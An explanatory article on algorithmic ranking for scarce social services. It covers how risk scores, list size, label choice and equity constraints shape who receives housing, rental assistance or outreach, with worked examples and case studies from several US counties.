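# Equity constraints in the algorithmic allocation of social services

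## Background: ranking people by risk when a service cannot help everyone

Many public services, such as supportive housing, rental assistance and mental health outreach, cannot help everyone who qualifies, so the agencies that run them have to choose. Some now use a predictive model, a statistical program that estimates from existing government records how likely each person is to suffer a particular harm, such as losing their home within a year. Many agencies also want to divide the help fairly between groups, for example between Black and White residents or between men and women. An equity constraint states this goal as a numerical condition on how selections, errors or outcomes are divided between groups, so that a ranking program can produce a final list that meets it.

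The agency assembles each person's records, and a model trained on past cases uses these records to estimate the probability of the harm, called the risk score. The agency then offers help to the k people with the highest scores, where k, the list size, is the number of people the service can take on in one round.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has ranked homeless people for long-term housing in this way since August 2020. Its model, the Allegheny Housing Assessment, uses shelter stays, criminal charges, health claims, child welfare referrals and benefit records to score each applicant from 1 to 10. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) reports that about 800 units came free in 2019, compared with more than 2,000 eligible households assessed. Families and single adults wait for separate units, and a staff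 member still makes the final referral.

In Los Angeles County, the Homelessness Prevention Unit contacts people who have not asked for help. The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, scores the risk of homelessness for people who have recently used county services and still have a home, and the unit offers some of them cash and a case manager. The unit serves about 700 people a year, according to *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025). The lab sends a list in order of risk, but the unit departs from a strict top-k rule by drawing half of the eligible names at random, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. The random draw provides a comparison group for a trial whose results are due in 2027.

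Johnson County, Kansas, has worked on a similar list for mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) describes a model that picks 500 people for each four-month window, because that is the programme's capacity.

### What the ranking replaces

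Rental assistance usually goes to whoever applies first. In Allegheny County, a tenant with an eviction notice phones a helpline, passes a check on income and rent owed, joins a waitlist, and gives a social worker her documents when her turn comes. Often the landlord has evicted her by then. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a ranking model built as an alternative, and reports that in a typical cohort about 50 of the 75 people who became homeless within a year had never applied for assistance. Prevention programmes in New York and Chicago also wait for people to call, according to LAist's *This LA County program can prevent homelessness*.

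Questionnaires are the other main method. Until 2020 Allegheny County ranked homeless people with the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), an interview that asks about self-harm, risky sexual behaviour and drug use. The result depends on what a person in crisis remembers and is willing to tell a stranger, and researchers have found racial bias in the tool. The county still uses a shorter questionnaire for the roughly 5% of people whose records contain too little data to score. Not every service has moved to records. *Serving Highest Needs* (Klingmann and Gross, 2026) studies Bay Area prevention programmes that use an assessment tool to direct money to the households at highest risk.

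Caseworkers can also judge who is at risk. Vajiac and colleagues cite a re-evaluation of a New York City prevention service in which a model with only 15 risk factors would have identified people at risk better than staff did.

All of these are rankings too. A queue ranks people by how early they called. It also divides help between groups in some proportion, though few agencies that run a queue have calculated that proportion. A model makes the division easier to see, which is partly why arguments about equity focus on models.

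### How to measure a list

A model learns to predict a label, which is the outcome recorded in past cases. In Los Angeles the label is any sign of homelessness in benefits, homeless services or health care records, so a person who sleeps in a car and never contacts an agency does not count as homeless. Allegheny County uses four labels for its housing score: a psychiatric hospital stay, a jail booking, four or more emergency room visits, and a return to a shelter or to street outreach, each within 12 months. The county trains its model only on people who did not receive housing, so the score estimates what will happen to someone if they do not receive housing.

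The base rate is the share of a population that will suffer the outcome, and it varies widely with the group the agency considers. In Allegheny County, the base rate for homelessness is 32% among people already seeking long-term housing and about 2% among tenants facing eviction. In the Johnson County jail project, the base rate is 12%.

Precision is the share of selected people who would suffer the outcome. Selecting people at random gives a precision equal to the base rate, so a precision figure is hard to interpret without the base rate. In the data behind the Los Angeles model, 24% of the people predicted to be at high risk became homeless, compared with 7% of the whole sample, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Preventing homelessness a statistical art to predict and measure the unknown* (2025). This is clearly better than chance, but about three in four of the people on the high-risk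 list did not become homeless.

Among people who would suffer the outcome, reach is the share who are on the list. Statisticians call this recall. Those left out are false negatives, so the false negative rate is 100% minus reach. California Policy Lab's *The Homelessness Prevention Unit* reports false negative rates of 56% for Black people, 63% for White people and 65% for Hispanic or Latino people, so the list reached 44%, 37% and 35%, respectively, of those who became homeless in each group.

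When a service assists people, false negatives do more harm than false positives. A family wrongly left off the list may end up in a shelter, whereas helping a family that would have managed anyway wastes money. Rodolfa and colleagues contrast this with punitive decisions such as denying bail, where a false positive is worse because someone is locked up for a harm they would not have done.

Precision and reach sound like competing aims, and in many uses of prediction they are, because a longer list catches more cases and wastes more places. With a fixed list size the competition disappears. Both measures count the same correct selections and only divide them by different numbers:

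precision = correct selections ÷ k

reach = correct selections ÷ N

where N is the number of people who will suffer the outcome. It follows that reach = precision × k ÷ N. Once k and the data are fixed, so is the ratio k ÷ N, and the two measures rise and fall together. Rodolfa and colleagues make the same point: whoever knows the precision of the top k can calculate its recall.

In Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), the part of the model that predicts homelessness has a precision of 65% in the top tenth of scores, with a base rate of 32%. The formula gives a reach of 0.65 × 0.10 ÷ 0.32, or 20%, which matches the county's table. By the same formula, even a perfect model could have reached only 31% of the people who became homeless with a list that short. Most of the false negatives therefore come from the shortage of places, and better prediction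 would not remove them.

The goals of wasting few places and finding many people in need therefore do not conflict, but an agency may have to trade off the total number of correct selections against how those selections are divided between groups.

### An example with two groups

An invented county has 10,000 households and enough money to help 160 of them. A model sorts the households into four risk bands, and its scores are exactly right. Of the households with a score of 30%, for example, 30% will become homeless without help.

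| Score | Households in A | Households in B | Will become homeless in A | Will become homeless in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 30% | 80 | 160 | 24 | 48 |
| 10% | 200 | 600 | 20 | 60 |
| 1% | 5,600 | 3,200 | 56 | 32 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4,000 | 160 | 160 |

The 160 households in the top band fill the list. Half of them, 80, would have become homeless, so precision is 50% against a base rate of 3.2%. Overall reach is 80 out of 320, or 25%. No other list of 160 can do better on average, because replacing any household in the top band with one from the 30% band lowers the expected number of correct selections by 0.2.

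The list includes 60 of the 160 households in group A that will become homeless, a reach of 37.5%, and 20 of the 160 in group B, a reach of 12.5%. A household in need in A is therefore three times as likely to get an offer, even though both groups have the same number of households in need and B, the smaller group, has the higher base rate (4% against 2.7%).

Overall reach is the average of the groups' reach, weighted by each group's share of the need. Here the shares are equal, so 37.5% and 12.5% average to 25%. Reach of 25% and 25%, or 10% and 40%, would give the same average, so the overall figure can't be used to tell which of these has happened.

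The model's scores pass the usual test, which is calibration. A score is calibrated if people with a score of 30% suffer the outcome 30% of the time, and likewise at every other level. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) distinguishes two versions of this property. Global calibration requires it only of the population as a whole, so among people with a score of 30%, the true risk could still be 40% in one group and 20% in another. Calibration within groups requires it of each group separately. The scores in the invented county are calibrated within groups, because in every band the risk is the same for A and B.

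The gap arises because need is spread differently across the risk bands in each group. In group A, 60 of the 160 households that will become homeless are in the top band. In group B, 108 of the 160 are in the two middle bands, with scores that are accurate but too low to make the list. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) treats it as a general statistical fact that error rates will differ between groups when their distributions of risk differ, even if each person's risk is estimated accurately.

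*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that a score can be calibrated within groups and also give equal average scores to people with the same outcome in each group only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. In the example, the households that will become homeless have an average score of about 25% in A and 19% in B. But equal base rates would not close the gap in reach. If group B had 2,000 more households with no risk at all, both groups would have 160 cases among 6,000 households, but the list and the reach of 12.5% would stay the same. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) also gives an example in which scores rank people unfairly even though they are calibrated in both groups and separate high risk from low equally well in each.

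People disagree about whether such a gap is wrong. Corbett-Davies and Goel would generally treat people of similar risk alike, and the list does this, since every household at 50% gets an offer and no household below it does. Rodolfa and colleagues ask instead whether people in need have an equal chance of help, and those in group B have a lower chance. The answer may depend partly on why B's scores cluster in the middle. "True" risk in this literature means risk given the information in the records. If an agency knows less about one group, that group's members will tend to get middling scores, and the scores can still be calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that judges applicants only by neighbourhood. Its scores may be calibrated, but it will still refuse creditworthy people who live in riskier neighbourhoods.

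### Objective, constraint and weight

An agency that wants to reduce the gap can define that goal in more than one way, and the definition it chooses affects who gets help.

An objective is a quantity to make as large as possible, here the number of correct selections. A constraint is a condition that any acceptable list must meet, even if meeting it lowers the objective. The limit of 160 places is already a constraint. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) frames bail decisions in the same way, with public safety as the objective and formal fairness conditions as the constraints. Without those conditions, the best rule is a single cut-off score for everyone, which is the rule that produced the list in the example.

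Unlike a constraint, a weight combines inefficiency and unfairness into a single sum. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness* (Tsang and Shehadeh, 2022) presents both forms. Let f be inefficiency and φ be unfairness. The constrained form minimises f while keeping φ at or below a limit η. The weighted form minimises f + γφ, where γ sets how much a unit of unfairness counts relative to a unit of inefficiency.

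Suppose the invented county measures unfairness as the difference in reach, which is 25 percentage points for the unconstrained list. If it subtracts a fifth of a correct selection for each point, that list scores 80 − 5 = 75, and a list with no gap is better only if it has more than 75 correct selections. If it subtracts half a correct selection for each point, the unconstrained list scores 67.5, and a list with no gap and 68 correct selections would be better. A constraint of equal reach would rule out the unconstrained list even if the best list with equal reach had only 30 correct selections.

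A constraint sets the gap, however many more households the agency must miss to meet it. A weight instead limits how many missed households the agency will accept for each percentage point cut from the gap, so the final gap is not fixed in advance. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) leans towards a weight, on the principle that those in greatest need deserve some priority "but not at unlimited cost". The drawback is that somebody has to decide, and defend in public, how many missed households a percentage point of equality is worth. A constraint with some slack, such as a gap of at most five points, is less strict but still does not limit the number of missed households.

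Weights can also shift help between groups when nobody has equity in mind. When Allegheny County updated its housing score, it gave the prediction of homelessness half of the total weight and each of the other three outcomes a sixth. The highest homelessness score now earns 15 points and the highest jail score 5. In the county's data, men have a 38% risk of homelessness within a year and women 26%. Under the new weights, the share of women falls from 30% to 23% among top-scoring single adults and from 83% to 71% among the families most likely to get housing. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services concluded that the update does not substantially shift the allocation. This conclusion is reasonable for race, since the shares barely change, but hard to accept for sex.

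## State the accuracy goal: what to predict, for whom, and how many to reach

An agency must decide what its list is for before it can judge whether the list is fair. An equity constraint divides correct selections between groups, and the label determines which selections count as correct. If the label misses more of one group's need than another's, a list can satisfy the constraint exactly and still serve the first group worse.

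Suppose that in the invented county, every group A household that loses its home goes to a shelter. In group B, 80 households beyond the 160 in the table lose their homes but end up in cars or on relatives' sofas and never enter the records. The county requires equal reach, and its list includes 40 of the 160 recorded cases in each group, so measured reach is 25% in both. If none of the 80 unrecorded households is on the list, true reach in B is 40 out of 240, or 17%. The county cannot detect the shortfall from its own data, because it uses the same label to train the model and to check it.

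The accuracy goal also includes the eligible population, the time horizon and the list size. Each can shift the balance between groups before anyone sets an equity constraint.

### Labels that record spending or service use

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) audited the best-known case, a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program used each patient's predicted health care costs as a measure of how ill the patient was. But Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally ill White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

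The audit covered 49,618 patients, 6,079 of them Black, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. All were at one academic hospital, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The problem is common, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the term "label bias" for any gap between the recorded outcome and the one that matters. Ordinary accuracy checks would have missed it here because, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out, the program predicted costs equally well for both races. For the same reason, a constraint that required equal accuracy on costs would have changed little.

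*Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, 2023) found that the choice of label could affect who got a place more than the choice of model. On health care data with a fixed number of places, switching between reasonable labels could change the selection more than switching between models that predicted one label almost equally well.

Labels for homelessness have a weakness similar to that of health costs. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) explains that recorded use of a public service reflects access as well as demand. On the day of one count in Allegheny County, 83% of homeless people were in shelters. Vajiac and colleagues argue that most of the others use a shelter at some point, particularly in winter, and that shelter-based labels miss more people in warmer places such as Los Angeles. Shelter records cannot show whether the people they miss differ by race or sex.

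Some agencies have better records. Kube, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, studied a large American metropolitan area where a single hotline handles all requests for homeless services. They counted a household as returning to homelessness if it asked for help again within two years, whether or not it got any. Of the 3,987 households that returned, 1,921 (48%) had called but received no further service, usually because none was available. A label that counted only services received would have missed these households, and it would have missed more if places had been scarcer.

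Choosing between two accurate labels can change who gets priority. Most people who enter a shelter in Allegheny County leave on their own within weeks, so a model that predicts any shelter stay will flag many people whose crisis will be short. *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County* describes a model that predicts long stays instead. Over 40% of the people it ranks highest go on to extended homelessness, more than three times the baseline rate. The county estimates that each housing unit would prevent about 2.4 times as many shelter days if it went to someone at highest risk of a long stay rather than to the average shelter resident.

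### Population, time horizon and list size

Black people make up 14% of Allegheny County's population. They made up 55% of tenants facing eviction in January 2019, and 59% of those tenants who became homeless within a year. A programme that starts from eviction filings therefore chooses from a mostly Black pool, whatever model it uses. It also excludes everyone who loses a home without a court case. Route Fifty's *Can AI help government prevent homelessness?* (2024) quotes the argument that a programme for the people at highest risk cannot be limited to eviction prevention.

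Johnson County's mental health outreach has a narrower eligibility rule. At any time, about 27,000 people have left the county jail in the past three years and are not back in it. The county considers only the 8,000 or so who live locally and have some record of mental health need, from its mental health centre, jail screening or ambulance notes. This excludes people whose illness was never recorded. If Black and Hispanic residents have less access to mental health care, as national research suggests, the rule may exclude more of them, although jail screening should catch some. Reach does not measure this exclusion because it is calculated only among eligible people who suffer the outcome, and it can even rise when the pool is narrowed.

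Time horizons also vary, from 18 months for the Los Angeles model, according to LAist, to 12 months for the Allegheny rental assistance model. Vajiac and colleagues chose a full year so that every label period would include a winter, when people who otherwise sleep outside are more likely to use a shelter. A six-month label starting in spring would miss those people and understate need in any group that avoids shelters until it gets cold. With any horizon, people who become homeless after it ends appear to be errors. Of 100 tenants whom the Allegheny model selected for May 2019, 25 became homeless within one year and 32 within four.

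Changing the list size can reverse a gap between groups. In the invented county, the 160 places go to households with a 50% risk. With 400 places, the county could also help everyone with a 30% risk, and with 1,200 it could add everyone with a 10% risk.

| List size | Reach in A | Reach in B |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 400 | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| 1,200 | 65% | 80% |

As the list grows, Group B goes from far behind to ahead, because so much of its need is in the middle bands. An agency that checks equity at one list size has to check again when its budget changes. It also has to check at the number of people it can help, since a check on the top tenth of scores may be a poor guide to equity among the top hundred people.

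### Three goals for rental assistance in Allegheny County

Vajiac and colleagues set out the accuracy goal before they built a model. The county can help 100 people a month, so they set the list size at 100. The eligible population was everyone with an active eviction filing from the past four months who was not already homeless, about 4,000 people in January 2019. The outcome to predict was any use of homeless services in the next 12 months. Their three goals were efficiency, measured by precision in the top 100; effectiveness, measured by reach; and equity, measured by comparing reach between groups.

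They left out the county's own eligibility rules on income and rent owed, because the rules change often and the records of past rules are poor. They also wanted the county to see who was most in need, even if those people did not qualify. Some people on the list might therefore be unable to get the money unless the rules change.

The team trained more than 5,000 versions of the model on county and state records from 2012 to 2023. To imitate real use, they trained the model in each test on data up to a certain date and checked its list against what happened the following year. They excluded tests during the COVID-19 eviction moratorium from average precision because so few people faced eviction then. The best models were a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors. The two models tied on precision and reach. The table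 compares the random forest with simpler methods.

| Method | Precision | Reach | Share found of those who became homeless without applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 20% | 22% | 28% |
| Most recently homeless first | 15% | 17% | 23% |
| Longest wait since the eviction order | 3% | 3% | not given |
| Random selection | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The model is ten times as precise as random selection, and much more precise than the rule that approximates the county's present queue. The second row is a more demanding comparison, because sorting tenants by the date they last used homeless services needs no machine learning and still produces three-quarters as many correct selections as the model. The difference between 28% and 23% in the last column amounts to two or three people a month.

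For race, the team aimed for higher reach among Black people than among White people (a ratio above 1) because Black people made up 60% of those who became homeless in its test data, far above their share of the county's population. Both models met this goal, with average ratios of 1.34 for the random forest and 1.14 for the logistic regression. For women compared with men, the ratios were 0.90 and 0.87. The paper's summary describes the system as equitable across race and gender, but its results section notes that both models slightly under-serve women and that the county needs to consider this further.

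Because the two models are equally accurate, the county could choose between them based on equity alone. The choice would depend on how the county defines equity. Under the team's goal, the random forest is better for both race and gender. If the goal were equal reach, the logistic regression would come closer for race and the random forest would come closer for gender.

The largest gap in the study is between people who have been homeless before and people who have not. The random forest reached 55% of the first group and 4% of the second, although first-time cases are about half of all cases. Its most useful predictor was the number of days since a person's last spell of homelessness, which doesn't exist for first-time cases. The present queue has a different bias. In a September 2021 cohort, over 80% of the people who received rental assistance had never been homeless. Giving the whole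 budget to the model's list would move much of the money away from first-time cases, even with the race ratio above its target. The team was considering separate models for the two groups and additional data. The review *Homelessness prediction models in high-income countries* recommends using such models to supplement help for people who ask for it, so that nobody is refused because of a low score.

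The team also ran the model on live data without acting on its predictions. Of the 100 people on its list for September 2022, 22 used homeless services within a year, in line with the earlier tests. Seventeen of those 22 had neither applied for nor received rental assistance. Twelve people on the list received rental assistance through the normal process, and four of them still used homeless services.

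These results concern prediction. A randomised trial was meant to test whether paying rent for people on the list would keep them housed, but no results appear to be public as of December 2026. The county has since run a pilot, and Data-Smart City Solutions' *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention* reports that many of the people who received help still have their homes. This is weak evidence without a comparison group, because four in five people on the model's list would not have entered homeless services within a year anyway. County officials also told the publication that money often works for families with children, while people at the highest risk tend to need other support, such as mental health care.

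### Ranking by risk or by expected benefit

If the officials are right, a perfect risk score could still send rent money to the wrong people. The benefit of helping someone is the difference between two risks:

expected benefit = risk without help − risk with help

Suppose rental assistance would cut one household's risk of homelessness from 60% to 55% and another's from 20% to 5%. Ranking by risk puts the first household ahead, but ranking by benefit puts the second ahead because assistance would reduce its risk by 15 percentage points instead of 5.

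Most agencies rank people by risk because they can estimate it from old records. Estimating a person's risk if they receive help requires data on people who received the service and similar people who did not, ideally from a randomised trial. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) used five such trials to compare ranking by risk with ranking by expected benefit. The trials tested grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and liquorice for sore throats after surgery.

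In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to gain more on average, but the estimates were imprecise, and the job training trial showed no visible relationship. When a model had to predict benefit from what was known about each participant beforehand, ranking by benefit did clearly better than ranking by risk only in the school trial. Sharma and Wilder then imitated a much better model by letting the ranking use participants' actual outcomes, which no agency could do. Ranking by benefit then did better in all five trials. Where it did better, a policymaker with a strong preference for helping high-risk people would usually still have favoured it, unless they valued a gain to someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as much as the same gain to someone at the 25th. The main obstacle is therefore that few social services have enough data on who benefits.

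The evidence on homelessness prevention is thin and partly contradictory. Phillips and Sullivan (2023, *Do homelessness prevention programs prevent homelessness?*) ran a randomised trial in Santa Clara County, California, and found that an average of nearly $2,000 in temporary aid cut homelessness by 3.8 percentage points from a base rate of 4.1%. The effect was larger for people who had been homeless before, which supports a list like Allegheny's. It was also larger for people without children, which is hard to reconcile with what Allegheny officials say about families. With a base rate of 4.1%, the trial's participants were also at much lower risk than the people on Allegheny's list.

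Los Angeles has results from a homelessness prevention program for people whom a model ranked as high risk. According to California Policy Lab's *New Report*, participants were 71% less likely to enter a shelter or meet a street outreach team within 18 months than similar people who did not enrol. But the 335 participants chose to enrol and the 1,285 people in the comparison group did not, so the groups may have differed from the start. Wave Publication's *Los Angeles homelessness prevention program shows mixed results in early study* raises the same caution.

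#### The Johnson County trial

Johnson County tested whether its outreach works best for people at high, medium or low risk of returning to jail. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which enrolled people from May 2019 to January 2020. Each month the county's crisis team tried to contact 100 people: 40 with scores near the very top, 40 drawn at random from the middle fifth of scores, and 20 from the bottom two-fifths. The team did not know anyone's risk level. A randomly assigned control group received only the county's existing services. The analysis counted everyone selected for outreach, including people the team never reached.

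The results suggest that outreach helped people at the highest risk more than people in the middle. The researchers had expected the reverse, because those at the highest risk might need more than a phone call and a visit. Effects on arrests and jail were small and inconsistent in the lower two tiers. The effects in the top tier are as follows, where the p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if outreach had no effect.

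| Outcome within a year, top tier | Control group | Change with outreach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the county's mental health services | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
| Arrested in the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
| Booked into jail | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 | 0.08 |

Only the increase in service use is well established. The change in jail bookings, the outcome the model predicts, could easily be due to chance. The paper is also an unfinished draft, and its text gives 3,221 participants while its table of sample sizes adds up to 1,523. The trial provides some, but not conclusive, support for ranking by risk for this particular service.

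The trial also shows that a label's meaning can change. In earlier tests, 82 of the 100 highest-scoring people returned to jail within a year, compared with 51% of the control group in the trial's top tier. The trial drew on a narrower population, which may explain part of the drop. The pandemic is another likely cause, since monthly bookings fell by about 40%. Bookings depend on what police and courts do, so a score can become wrong even if the person's behaviour stays the same.

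The model's accuracy differed by race. In the earlier data, among people who later returned to jail, White people were selected at a 50% higher rate than non-White people. A later study of four public services tried to remove this gap. The model separated high from low risk about equally well for each race near the top of the scores, but did worse for Black people in the middle and lower ranges. If outreach had worked best at medium risk, as the researchers expected, the county would have had to choose people from the range where the model was least accurate for Black residents.

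#### Assigning services by benefit

Kube and colleagues tried the alternative on paper. Their model estimated each household's probability of returning to homelessness under each of four services: emergency shelter, transitional housing, short-term rental help and homelessness prevention. For every week of data, a second program then assigned each household i to one service j so as to minimise the expected number of returns:

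minimise Σ pᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that household i returns if it gets service j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if it gets that service and 0 if not. No service could take more households than it actually took that week.

Over 166 weeks and 10,043 households, expected returns fell from 2,855 under the real assignments to 2,611, a cut of 8.5%. The paper reports a more cautious 5.6%, measured against the 2,765 households that did return. About 35% of households got a service with a lower predicted risk of return, 44% kept the same service, and 21% got one with a higher risk. When the researchers barred any increase in a household's predicted risk of more than five percentage points, expected returns rose only to 2,644, but 17% of households were still worse off, most of them slightly.

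This assignment shifted help between groups, although that was not one of its goals. Among households headed by men, 43% gained, compared with 31% of those headed by women, and about a fifth of each group lost. Among households already homeless when they sought help, 80% gained, while among those about to lose their homes, 5% gained and 36% lost. Households that lost had an average of 1.4 children, compared with 0.5 for those that gained. All of these figures depend on predictions from records in which staff chose who got which service instead of assigning services at random, so unrecorded differences between households could distort them.

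A follow-up, *Community- and data-driven homelessness prevention and service delivery*, turned such predictions into simple priority rules for groups local people identified as important, such as families and people with health conditions. In simulations, the rules reduced homelessness overall and narrowed disparities for female and unaccompanied youth.

Ranking by benefit does not guarantee equity, but an equity constraint on risk scores can fail to account for what happens after people receive help. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (2022) shows that ranking people by vulnerability will usually leave groups with unequal outcomes, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. Zezulka and Genin (2024) found that, in programmes for unemployed people, requiring risk predictions to give men and women equal selection rates or equal reach undermined efforts to close the gender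 gap in long-term unemployment. Accurate predictions of how each person would fare in each programme allowed better targeting.

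## Choose what should be equal, and between which groups

An agency that wants to divide help fairly has to choose which groups to compare and what should be equal between them. The equal quantity could be the share of each group that gets a place, the share of people in need who are identified, the money spent, or the share of people who end up homeless. In the invented county, group A gets 120 of the 160 places if the agency picks the people with the highest scores, but only 4 under one of the definitions below.

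### Seven definitions

For each group, let n be the number of eligible households, N the number that would lose their homes without help, k the number selected, and c the number of correct selections. Let M be the money spent on the group and h the number of households that lose their homes despite the programme.

| Requirement | What must hold | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | k ÷ n is the same in every group | The same share of each group gets help |
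| Equal reach | c ÷ N is the same in every group | Households in need have the same chance of help in every group |
| Reach in proportion to base rate | (c ÷ N) ÷ (N ÷ n) is the same in every group | A group with twice the base rate gets twice the reach |
| Equal precision | c ÷ k is the same in every group | A place is equally likely to go to a household in need |
| Guaranteed minimum share | c ÷ N is at least t in every group | The list finds at least a share t of each group's need |
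| Equal spending per head | M ÷ n is the same in every group | Each group gets the same money per eligible household |
| Equal outcomes after help | h ÷ n is the same in every group | The same share of each group ends up losing its home |

The next table shows how the county would split its 160 places under each requirement if it took the highest scores first within each group. The guaranteed minimum is a reach of 20%, every place costs the same, and the last row assumes that help always works.

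| Requirement | Places for A | Places for B | Reach in A | Reach in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 40 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Equal precision | 120 | 40 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Equal selection rates, or equal spending per head | 96 | 64 | 30% | 17% |
| Guaranteed minimum of 20% | 80 | 80 | 25% | 20% |
| Equal reach | 70 | 90 | 22% | 22% |
| Reach in proportion to base rate | 53 | 107 | 17% | 25% |
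| Equal outcomes after help | 4 | 156 | 1% | 34% |

Requiring equal precision would not change the original list, because every household on it has a 50% risk. A county could report that its list meets this standard even though a household in need is three times as likely to get an offer in A as in B.

### The idea of justice behind each definition

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) shows that the usual fairness measures differ mainly in who is assumed to have a claim to help. Equal selection rates assume that everyone eligible has the same claim, whatever their need. Equal reach assumes that only people who would suffer the outcome have a claim. Equal precision compares only the people who were selected, and mostly protects the funder against wasted places.

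The usual objection to equal selection rates is that they ignore need. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of job training. If discrimination makes women more likely than men to stay unemployed, equal rates still give both the same chance of a training place. An agency could also meet the requirement by helping the least vulnerable members of every group. One remedy is to require equal rates only among people with the same risk score, which researchers call conditional statistical parity. The county's original list already does this, so the remedy would not change the gap in reach.

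Requiring equal selection rates also assumes that a place benefits whoever gets it. Baumann and colleagues describe a cancer drug that is worth taking only for patients with at least an even chance of avoiding severe side effects. In their example, minority patients are more likely to have side effects, so a hospital that equalised treatment rates would give the drug to minority patients it would harm on average. Social services can do harm too. One of the 13 Los Angeles policymakers interviewed for *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) said that a shared shelter can re-traumatise someone who has spent a long time in jail.

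Equal reach expresses equality of opportunity, the principle that group membership should not affect the chance of help among people with the same need. Those with the most reason to object are the 50 households in A with a 50% risk that lose their places to households in B with a 30% risk. Kuppler and colleagues object for a different reason. They argue that need can justify a larger share of help but not a different chance of being misjudged, so they prefer equal accuracy, meaning the same share of correct predictions in every group. Equal accuracy is a poor test for a scarce service. The county's original list classifies 97.3% of households in A and 96% in B correctly, and an empty list would produce the same percentages.

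Equal reach also faces what philosophers call the levelling-down objection. The county could achieve equal reach of 12.5% by giving each group 40 places and leaving 80 empty, but group B would gain nothing. An agency using equal reach therefore also needs a rule that all places be filled. Another answer is the maximin principle, which *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) defines as doing the best possible for the worst-off group. In the county, both approaches lead to the same 70 and 90 places.

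A guaranteed minimum comes from sufficientarianism, the view that everyone should have enough and that inequality above that level does not matter. Kuppler and colleagues note the standard objections that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that the theory offers no guidance above it. Scarcity also limits how high the minimum can be. With 160 places, the county cannot guarantee both groups a reach of more than about 22%.

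Equal spending per head, which equalises money, is the simplest form of egalitarianism. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) gives an example against equal division in which ten people each need five units of something to survive, but there are only forty units. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, while giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. The example is a strong argument against splitting a rent budget into equal payments too small to stop any eviction. It is a weaker argument against equal spending between groups, because an agency can give each group its share of the money and still pay for whole places. A better objection to that is that costs differ. If households in B were larger and cost twice as much to house, equal spending would give B half as many places per head as A.

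### Why missed people matter most, and how to count them

In *Case Study*, Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020) set out a framework for choosing among measures of error. They worked with a unit of the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office that tries to help people who are repeatedly charged with minor offences. The unit wanted to prepare social service plans for the 150 people most likely to face a new case or jail booking within six months. It would use a plan only if the person came back, so a false positive wasted some staff time but harmed nobody. A false negative meant that someone came back and no plan was ready.

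An agency using the framework first checks whether a programme punishes or assists people. It then compares false positives between groups if the programme punishes, and false negatives if it assists. It can divide a group's false negatives by the number of people in the group, the number not selected (the false omission rate), or the number in need (the false negative rate).

Neither the false negative rate nor the false omission rate is very informative when the list is tiny. In January 2017 the office's data included 415,614 people with more than one earlier case or booking, and 18,374 of them had a new one within six months. The model's list of 150 included 109 of those 18,374. The false negative rate was therefore 99.4%, and a perfect list would have lowered it only to 99.2%. The false omission rate was 4.40%, compared with 4.42% if the unit had helped nobody. In each group, the false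 omission rate will be almost the same as the base rate, so if base rates differ, no choice of 150 names can make the false omission rates equal.

Reach is 100% minus the false negative rate, but it makes differences between groups easier to see. Reach was 0.66% among White people and 0.81% in the group where it was highest, a ratio of 1.23. The corresponding false negative rates are 99.34% and 99.19%, and their ratio rounds to 1.00. The team therefore compared reach and found that Hispanic people were considerably under-represented on the list. Rodolfa and colleagues later used the same measure for Johnson County's mental health outreach.

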